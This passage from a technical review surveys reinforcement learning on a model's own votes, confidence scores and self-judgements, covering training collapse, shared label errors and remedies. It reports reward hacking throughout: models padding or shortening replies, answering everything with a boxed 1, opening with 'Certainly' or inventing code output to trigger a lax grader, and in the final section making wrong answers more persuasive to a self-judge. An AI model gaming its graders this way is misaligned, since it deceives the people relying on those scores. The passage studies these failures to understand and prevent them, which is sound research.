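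The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the full update. If $\epsilon_k = 1 - p_k$ is the probability still on other answers at step $k$, and $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, then

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the fraction covered at that step. The quotient grows with $p_k$, so its starting value serves as a lower bound. For a 40 percent start and β = 1 it is 0.41. If every step covers at least a tenth of the distance, $\epsilon$ shrinks by at least 4 percent each time and has to reach zero. (The appendix prints a tighter bound that holds only in the limit, but the one from the starting share is sufficient.) The advertised rate requires full updates. With steps of one tenth, the factor per step approaches 0.94, compared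 with 0.37 for full ones.

The assumption of a stable majority is the weaker of the two. He et al. tested it by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote, and the winning answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 12.7 percent at the first step to 39.4 percent at the tenth and 99.8 percent at the fiftieth. Ordinary training runs use far fewer attempts per vote. If a model splits 55 to 45 between two answers and each vote uses only three attempts, the less likely answer wins about 43 percent of the time. Training still favours the more likely answer on average, but when the two are close, chance early in training can decide which one takes over.

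He and colleagues also trained on 25 individual problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, for 100 passes each. They used the average log-probability as the reward, so these runs test sharpening in general, not the theorem about votes. They tracked the greedy answer, the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. This answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer. On the two problems that became right, the highest-scoring attempt was usually correct even though the greedy answer began wrong, which can happen when the reward compares whole replies.

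### Two perfect scores

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions several times. Half of its attempts are right, and its majority answer is right on 65 of the questions. If training makes the model always give its initial majority answer, every attempt agrees with the vote and the reward is perfect. Pass@1 rises from 50 to 65 percent, which is why training on votes usually helps at first. But on the other 35 questions, the model no longer gives the correct answer in any attempt.

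The degenerate solution, giving the same answer to all 100 questions, also earns a perfect reward. Accuracy then falls to the share of questions for which that answer is correct, which may be close to zero.

Both outcomes get the same reward, and training stops at either one. But the derivation above leads only to the first, because it assumes that each question has its own answer distribution. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to all questions, so the derivation doesn't rule out the second.

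### What happened in long runs

Shafayat and colleagues saw a model reach the second outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition problems, using a vote among 32 attempts at each problem in place of the true answer. Accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as in a parallel run that used the true answers. It peaked between 400 and 600 steps at roughly twice its starting level, about three quarters of what the parallel run eventually reached.

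Then the vote reward jumped, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 as the final answer and a few unrelated words. One reply consisted of "espionage" and the boxed 1. The vote counted only the final answer, so the rest of the reply could turn into noise without lowering the reward, whereas a confidence reward would have given such noise a lower score.

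Nobody who read that reply would accept it, unlike the persuasive errors that human raters approved. A wrong majority answer that the model has learned to give consistently is harder to notice, because the working shown with it can still look normal.

Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and has had no extra training on reasoning, also collapsed on DAPO. The training problems also made a difference. On MATH, an easier collection with 12,000 training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept pace with the run that used true answers and collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

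He and colleagues repeated the exercise on DAPO with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tried to prevent the problem by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Nearly all settings eventually degraded, and the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that only its timing varies.

One of their own comparisons makes that conclusion look too strong. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. But when they trained a model related to Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, its rewards stayed more than 80 percent accurate for the whole run. It might also have failed in a longer run. The timing of failure clearly depends on the starting model, and He and colleagues use it to compare base models.

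### Three ways to become confident

Different rewards give high scores to different wrong outputs. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, tuning the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answer matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform, on average | Gradual decline |
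| Probability | High product of the probabilities of all tokens | Ever shorter answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty over the next token | Repetition |

Answers shrink because the score depends on the probability of the whole reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token reply about 0.00003. Leaving out the working therefore raises the score far more than getting it right.

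Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the incentive to give short answers but creates an incentive to pad them with predictable text. If a 100-token reply has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 900 tokens of repeated text, which the model can predict almost perfectly at −0.01 each, raises the average to about −0.06 without improving the original 100 tokens. He et al. suggest that averaging would probably fix the bias towards short answers. It might, but a model trained on trajectory-level entropy, which is already that average, padded its replies with repetition.

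Majority voting and self-certainty were the two slowest to fail, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Majority voting scores only final answers, as He and colleagues point out, so tricks with individual tokens earn no reward. They attribute the slow decline under self-certainty to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which pushes the model less aggressively than maximising probability directly. This second explanation is more tentative because they did not test it separately.

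*No Free Lunch* gives the most detailed account of what confidence rewards do before they fail. It covers several small Qwen models trained on 7,500 MATH problems with the three averaged rewards in the table. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, generally improved for about 20 steps and then got worse. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4 percent to 58.3 percent at step 20, then fell to 45.4 percent at step 80. With either entropy reward, training of the same model broke down completely by step 40.

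Most of the early gain had little to do with mathematics. The researchers sorted the answers of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 by whether they were right and whether they were in the required box. Right answers in the right format went from 260 to 288 over the first 20 steps. Counting right answers in any format, the total was 291 at the start and 289 at step 20, so the model had learned to present its answers and not to find more of them. By step 40 the total was down to 261. (The text of the study gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers in its own table.)

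One algebra problem, finding the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$, illustrates the change. The correct remainder is $-13x + 3$. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found it after about 2,800 tokens, then kept reconsidering whether to write it as $3 - 13x$ until it hit the length limit without boxing an answer. After 40 steps of training on token-level entropy, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, its solution was even shorter, but it added the $x$ terms incorrectly, did not check the sum and answered $-5x + 3$.

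The researchers connect this with a decline in words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which mark the points where a model reconsiders. A model is usually uncertain at these points, so a reward for certainty discourages such words. With self-certainty as the reward, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's replies fell from 5.4 to 3.4 percent over 80 steps. The link to accuracy is plausible but not certain, since in Qwen3-4B the frequency levelled off after 20 steps while accuracy on MATH500 continued to fall for a while.

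A model that already formats its answers well has less to gain. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, fell from 63.6 to 49.6 percent on MATH500 under self-certainty. The exception was a small Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, which rose from 53.2 to 67.0 percent and was still improving when the run stopped at step 80. The larger specialised model in the voting experiment peaked only after 400 steps, so 80 steps are too few to show that the small model would avoid the decline.

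The two studies seem to disagree about the role of entropy, the model's overall uncertainty. *No Free Lunch* argues that improvement depends on high initial entropy. When it tested blends of the base and instruction-tuned models, the more uncertain blends generally gained more. He and colleagues observe that base models start with higher entropy yet collapse sooner, and conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine the outcome. Both observations can be true, because an uncertain model has more formatting mistakes to correct in the first 20 steps and also more questions on which its answer is unsettled and later training can push it either way.

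### Why the number of questions matters

The same algorithm can be stable on a small set of problems but collapse on a larger one. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, for 600 steps each, using votes as the reward. The runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and the runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

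On 32 problems, the vote reward approached its maximum while true accuracy on those problems stayed high. This is the first of the two perfect scores, with each question locked onto its own answer. Shafayat and colleagues saw much the same when they trained on the 30 questions of a competition exam. The attempts at nearly every question converged on a single response, and accuracy didn't drop. (He and colleagues found that scores on other problems could improve even when nearly all 32 votes were wrong.)

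He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice that. But the same number of steps meant very different amounts of repetition. At 32 problems per step, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512 and barely more than once in the largest. On a small set, the model's attempts at each problem soon all agree, so the advantages vanish and training effectively stops. A large set still has problems on which the attempts disagree, and training on each of these pushes the model further towards agreement.

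That accounts for why the pressure continues, but not for why different questions should end up with the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism for this. Imagine $N$ questions with two possible answers each, and write the log-odds between the answers to question $i$ as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or a habit of format. If three attempts vote and $p$ is the probability of the first answer, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

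$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is positive when the first answer leads and negative when the second does.

At the start, half the questions lean each way, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then moves $v$ slightly towards the first answer, the questions that lean towards that answer push harder and the others push less, so $v$ moves further. This holds while neither answer has a probability above about 79 percent. Once the likelier answer passes that level, the effect reverses and the shift in $v$ dies away.

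The outcome depends on which happens first. Each question becomes confident through its own $u_i$, which gets only $1/N$ of the training, while $v$ gets contributions from all the questions. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer and the tilt has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

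where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $a$ is the log-odds with which the questions start and $F^*$ is the largest value $F$ can take. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and questions that start at 62 percent confidence, the critical number in simulations was about 536. Below it, each question kept its own answer. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 percent to 50, which is chance when there are two answers.

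The figure of 536 is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found only by coincidence, since a different $\lambda$ would have changed it by orders of magnitude. Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to identify which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version's output flipped whenever the two groups swapped places, so it could not be pushed towards the same answer on every input, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned, and a stronger bias made it more frequent.

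Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory predicted exact outcomes poorly even in the small network. In one condition it predicted that the tilt would not grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Hwang and Hwang (2026) provide some support from a real language model in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with rewards for agreement. The model answered each question with one of ten letters, and its answers to most questions converged on the same letter. Unrelated questions can easily share a single-letter answer, so the effect may be weaker when answers are long numbers or formulas.

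Ding's account also fits a result that the number of questions alone can't explain. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of DAPO, the roughly 5,800 problems on which its attempts already agreed most. Three passes produced no collapse, even though this subset is more than ten times as large as the 512-question set on which training always failed for He and colleagues. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is loose. But on Ding's account, a common tilt can't grow on questions where the model is already confident, which may also be why the run on the easier MATH problems lasted longer.

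### Stopping the slide

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and Shafayat and colleagues found that they could locate the peak with true answers to just 1 percent of the problems. This still requires some labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

Another of their remedies removes the reward for giving one answer to everything. They had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained against those fixed labels. A model that always answers 1 then scores only on problems whose stored label is 1. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached when the vote was updated during training. But the stored labels include every mistake in the original votes, so this remedy prevents the second of the two perfect scores but not the first.

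Ding tried a bonus for variety in the answers pooled across questions. It worked as intended in the simplified model. In the small network, it stopped the answers from converging on one value, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another pattern that kept the answers balanced but was unrelated to the task.

A bonus for variety within each question aims at the first problem, the loss of minority answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate how large such a bonus has to be. Suppose $G$ attempts answer a question and $N_a$ of them give answer $a$. Each of those attempts receives an extra reward of $-c\log(N_a/G)$, which is larger for rarer answers. When a question is close to locking in, the typical group that still carries any signal has $G-1$ attempts with the leading answer and one with something else. The leading attempts each earn $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, and the odd one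 out earns $c\log G$. The odd one out scores higher when

$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

With natural logarithms, the threshold is 0.37 for groups of 16, 0.51 for groups of 8, and 0.91 for the four attempts at the coat question. If $c$ is 1, the lone answer of 96 earns 1.39 and each answer of 100 earns 1.29, so training favours 96. If $c$ is 0.5, the answer of 96 earns 0.69 and each answer of 100 earns 1.14, so training favours 100.

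This threshold assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 that is close to locking in, the division widens the gap between the two vote rewards from 1 to about 4.1. A bonus added afterwards isn't scaled up in the same way, so the threshold for rescuing that group rises from 0.37 to 1.53. A question whose answers are still widely spread needs a smaller bonus than this, but in Hwang and Hwang's calculations it still needs 2.3 to 3.2 times as much as with a bonus added before the division.

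The test of this prediction used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 problems from MATH500, selected so that the initial vote was wrong on half of them. Training ran for 200 steps with groups of 8 attempts. Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the initially undecided problems collapsed onto a single answer, depending on the random seed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to between 0 and 2 percent. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, with 62 to 77 percent collapsing. Varying $c$ placed the first threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the second between 1.2 and 1.8, in line with the predicted values of 0.51 and 1.38.

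Two more familiar measures are less effective than commonly believed. According to their analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model settles on one answer to a question, but not whether it does. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its reference, but by their rough comparison the usual weight of 0.001 is far too small to prevent collapse.

Preventing lock-in is also easier than undoing it. Hwang and Hwang show this for a simpler kind of exploration, which pulls the answers towards equal probability. The reward is the chance that another attempt gives the same answer. If there are ten possible answers and the model starts with no preference among them, a pull of strength 0.1 is enough to keep it that way. Once one answer has half the probability or more, the pull must exceed 0.28 to undo the lock-in.

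None of these forms of exploration depends on whether an answer is correct. If three of the four answers to the coat question had been 96, the same bonus would have protected the single answer of 100. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, any term that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. A rare answer becomes more common, but the push weakens as it does, so the answer never overtakes the most common one. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier.

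With the bonus, the trained model produced the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts on 71.0 percent of the problems, compared with 56.1 percent without it. But the bonus also lowered pass@1 after training from 48.1 percent to 36.5 percent, close to the untrained model's 35.4 percent. Much of the gain in pass@1 from voting comes from abandoning minority answers, so a method that keeps them loses most of that gain.

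The extra correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model, trained to score the steps of a solution, to choose the best of 32 attempts. Its accuracy was 56.9 percent on attempts from the model trained with the bonus, 52.6 percent on attempts from the model trained without it, and 60.3 percent on attempts from the untrained model.

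## When wrong self-made labels still teach, and when they mislead

A vote among a model's own answers can't reveal that the most common one is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this with a theorem that the reward from a vote carries no more information about correctness than the answers that went into it. If training on one question didn't affect the others, training on votes could raise pass@1 no higher than the accuracy of the model's majority vote before training.

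Real runs exceed that limit. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes, its majority accuracy on MATH500 rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, and even its pass@1 ended above 66.4. Wilson and colleagues also collected six published comparisons between votes and true labels on separate training questions, in which voting delivered 55 to 100 percent of the improvement that true labels did.

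Wrong self-made labels can still teach partly because they can produce mostly correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a run by Zuo and colleagues in which, at the start, 37 percent of the majority answers were correct but 92 percent of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which feeds rewards back to the model as text without changing its parameters, calls this the "lucky reward".

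But rewards that are right by luck don't teach the model to answer the question correctly. Suppose that, in 16 attempts at a hard question, three agree on a wrong answer, one is correct and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer. The majority vote marks those twelve as wrong, which they are, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. The correct attempt still gets an advantage of −0.19, and only the three attempts with the popular wrong answer get a positive one.

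### One update for many questions

Wilson and colleagues argue that the mistake is looking at one question at a time. For each question, the optimiser computes a gradient, the direction to change the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It then adds the gradients for a batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters that all the questions share.

A question's own gradient has little influence on how training changes the model's output on that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in all three models tested.

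The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. By a first-order estimate, the update from the votes still raised the expected true score on 82 percent of them, because the other questions pushed the model in a useful direction. Some questions outside the training set improved too. Of the 134 hardest MATH500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps. That is about three times the rate at which answers flipped when the researchers only drew new samples. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

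### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wrong labels can still mislead a model if they contain shared errors, which push it in a common direction. If a model misreads a digit in one question and misses a case in another, the two errors probably have little in common. But a model that treats equal percentage increases and decreases as cancelling out will produce wrong labels for the coat question and every question like it, and each of those labels reinforces the same mistake.

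Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{true}} + M$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that true labels would have given on the same attempts. The shrinkage $s$ is the fraction of that update that is missing, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection $M$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$ and turns the actual update away from that direction.

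Suppose a batch has 100 questions and each true label contributes a step of length 1 to the north. The vote is wrong on 25 questions, and each of these instead adds a step of length 2 in some perpendicular direction. The batch moves 75 units north instead of 100, so the shrinkage is 0.25.

If the 25 sideways steps point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Their combined length grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 2 × √25 = 10, which turns the update by 8 degrees. If they all point east, they add up to 50 and turn it by 34 degrees. In a batch of 10,000 questions with the same error rate, the northward part is 7,500. Unrelated errors then add up to about 100 and turn the update by less than 1 degree, while shared errors add up to 5,000 and still turn it by 34 degrees.

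Gradients from true labels don't all point north either. For $B$ vectors of equal length $\ell$ whose average pairwise cosine is $\rho$,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\| = \ell\,\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

The sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$ when $\rho = 0$ and as $B$ when $\rho = 1$. A small positive $\rho$ makes little difference until $B$ reaches about $1/\rho$, after which the common direction dominates. In Qwen3-4B-Base, $\rho$ was about 0.02 for true-label gradients on questions with a correct majority, so that threshold is near 50 questions. For the errors introduced by votes, $\rho$ was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

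### Comparing the updates

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every attempt and reweighted the same attempts under each reward. They did this for three Qwen models and two Llama models, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions. When the researchers split the questions into halves, the cosine between the two true-label updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. They therefore corrected for this sampling noise with

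$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where $X$ compares the vote update on one half with the true-label update on the other, $Y$ compares true labels with true labels, and $Z$ compares votes with votes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three values were 0.399, 0.438 and 0.362, so $c$ is about 1.00. It was within about 0.01 of 1 for all five models, which means that votes and true labels push in the same direction on average.

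The precision varied by model. The 95 percent interval started at 0.988 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but at 0.92 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which would allow an angle of 23 degrees. A single batch is also further off than the average. On one set of 256 questions, the vote update was 26 degrees from the true-label update before training and 14 degrees from it after 20 steps.

The comparison leaves out questions that the model always or never gets right, because true labels give no gradient on them. Votes often give a gradient on the questions it never gets right, since several wrong attempts can agree. Including both kinds of question in the test on Qwen3-4B-Base left $c$ close to 1, at 0.985, but increased the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the true-label update. So votes on questions that are far too hard add noise, though this noise seems to have no common direction.

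### Flipping labels on purpose

In another test, the researchers corrupted true labels by flipping a fraction of the rewards at random, or by flipping the same fraction systematically, marking the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect attempts as correct. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Values above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Noise-corrected cosine with true labels |
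|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

If each reward $r$ flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the original. Flipping 30 percent of the rewards therefore leaves 40 percent of the expected update, in the same direction, and flipping half reduces it to zero.

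When labels are flipped according to length, the errors favour short attempts on every question, so they add up. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the update points slightly away from the one that true labels would produce.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the coherence of errors matters and their rate doesn't. That is too strong for shared errors, because raising the share of labels flipped by length from 10 to 30 percent made the update much worse while barely changing the errors' coherence. The size of the errors also matters. The learned reward model's errors were even more coherent than those from flipping by length, but its update was only about 11 degrees off. Its shortfall is statistically clear but small on these mathematics questions. Self-certainty, the confidence reward, did worse on the two Llama models, at 0.76 and 0.79.

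An intact direction also doesn't guarantee good training. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH500 with rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on only 30 percent.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, followed shared errors through whole training runs on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid the format. A grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and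 accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen, because a model can learn to trigger an error that was rare at first, which a gradient comparison at a single step can't detect.

### What true labels still add

Training on true labels still gave better results. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 23.7 points in pass@1 on MATH500 with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Majority accuracy differed more, rising from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with votes and to 84.5 percent with true labels. Doubling the number of questions per batch didn't close the gap on the hardest problems, so too little averaging within a batch doesn't explain the remaining difference.

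One possible cause is that small errors build up across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-label gradients. Although 0.03 is low, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, all labelled with the model's own incorrect answers. Results from an earlier version of this dataset had suggested that wrong labels do little harm, but at least 16 percent of its "wrong" labels were correct. After Zhu and Kang removed those, accuracy on MATH500 was 9 points lower than with clean labels, and no higher than when the model was rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

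This is consistent with the gradient comparison. In a typical batch, votes are right on many questions, and these correct votes supply the common direction that outweighs the errors. But Zhu and Kang removed every correct label. Their milder mixtures show that wrong labels are still harmful, since making 10 percent of the labels wrong lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points.

The training evidence for votes also depends heavily on Qwen models, which can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true labels, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. The gradient comparison is better evidence in this respect because it includes Llama models.

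### Repeated questions and collapse

Wilson and colleagues expect votes to mislead when training repeats the same questions until errors in the votes accumulate. But in experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable on small sets of questions that the model saw hundreds of times, and collapsed on large sets. These accounts are partly compatible, because repetition can ruin a model's answers to individual questions without changing its general behaviour.

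Training on wrong self-made labels can make a model worse at individual questions. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 attempts was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the vote. After 100 steps of training on them, no vote matched the true answer. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study the same danger on fixed sets of questions. They report that their three models together lost 21.6 percent of the problems and newly learned 0.7 percent. Pass@1 still stayed level or rose, because the models became more consistent on other questions.

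On a small set, though, training effectively stops once the attempts agree, which limits how much the rest of the model can change. It is harder to explain why scores on other problems rose during the run with 32 wrong majorities. That set had almost no correct labels to outweigh the errors, and it was smaller than the batch size at which a common direction starts to dominate. Perhaps wrong labels also have something useful in common. Wilson and colleagues found that, on questions with a wrong majority, the vote gradients were at least as well aligned with each other as the true-label gradients. They did not identify what the gradients shared, but it could plausibly be formatting, since Zhu and Kang's wrong labels worked about as well as a reward for boxing an answer.

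Repetition can't explain the collapse on large sets, where the model saw each problem only once or twice. Ding's mechanism, in which the model begins to favour the same answer to many questions, would turn unrelated errors into shared ones during training. Voting could therefore be harmless at step 20 but ruin training by step 500. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues measured errors only up to step 20 of 26-step runs.

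### Measuring a model's bias towards itself

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose three measures of how self-grading goes wrong in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*. Noise is the average difference between the reward an attempt gets and the reward it deserves. Coupling is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward the model would give based only on its own attempts. Skew is the ratio of under-rewarding to over-rewarding, minus the ratio that random flips would produce.

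In the coat question, one attempt is correct and three say 100. If we add an easy question whose four attempts are all correct, voting grades four of the eight attempts wrongly, so the noise is 0.5. Voting under-rewards one correct attempt and over-rewards three wrong ones, a ratio of 1/3. Random flips would affect the five correct and three wrong attempts at the same rate, giving a ratio of 5/3. The skew is the first ratio minus the second, or −1.33, which means wrong answers get too much reward. Coupling is 1, as it always is when a model's own votes are the reward.

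The researchers varied these quantities separately while training a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding. Coupling strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong. In runs with real votes, noise built up and shifted towards over-rewarding.

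None of the three measures shows whether the errors on different questions point the same way. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random gives the same noise as flipping 20 percent by length, but random flips preserve the direction of the update, while flips by length nearly destroy it. The measures are better for tracking how a run deteriorates than for predicting whether its errors will cancel.

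The proposed remedy is to pool two models' answers, so that neither model is graded only by itself. In a later version of the paper, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, the full method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 37.5 percent, compared with 33.0 percent using one model's votes and 38.9 percent using true labels. Pooling can remove mistakes that only one model makes, but probably not a misconception that both learned in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges together gave only about as much information as two independent judges would.

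*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that a checker's mistakes also tend to occur together among attempts at the same question, although the question's difficulty may partly explain this. If the checker wrongly rejects every attempt, the model learns nothing from that question, but it isn't pushed in a wrong direction.

### Are human biases shared errors?

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-generated labels can add systematic bias as well as random noise. The same is probably true of human ratings, though this is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues did not directly compare gradients from people's judgements. A rater who misreads one program and overlooks a condition in another makes unrelated mistakes, which should mostly cancel. But a rater who prefers confident or agreeable replies rewards the same quality in many conversations, so the bias should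 add up. Training a reward model on many ratings may even concentrate this bias by averaging out unrelated mistakes while preserving the raters' preferences.

Evidence on people's labelling mistakes is inconclusive here. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset of database queries and found that training on the original labels gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They didn't test whether the mistakes leaned in the same direction, and the labels were reference answers rather than ratings of replies.

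A model can also learn biases that cancel out on average. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models preferred agreement with a false belief on some prompts and correction on others, so the average effect might be small. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned a bias that barely affected the average, since only 2 percent of users were gameable. A model's own misconceptions could escape notice in the same way. Questions about successive percentage changes may be rare in a batch, so errors on them would hardly change the batch's average effect, even if every vote on them taught the model that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out.

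## When the model judges its own answers: persuasion returns

When the model's answer to the coat question is chosen by majority vote, 100 euros wins only because most attempts give that answer. A judge that reads each attempt can reward even a rare wrong answer if the reasoning behind it is convincing.

Suppose four attempts again give 96, 100, 100 and 100 euros. The judge accepts the correct answer, 96, and two wrong ones with tidy working, but rejects the last because it contradicts itself halfway through. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +0.25 and the rejected one gets −0.75. Training then reinforces the tidy wrong answers as strongly as the correct one, so the model learns to avoid bad arguments for 100 euros but not the answer itself.

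### Higher marks, same accuracy

Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using Qwen3-4B as both the model being trained and the judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then graded every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and answers graded 0.5 or higher were accepted. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

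Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed format to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would receive many wrong answers.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. In longer runs of five rounds, checked on 128 test questions, the pass rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

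Since the same model writes the answers and grades them, the pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient. To check, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before. They had a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

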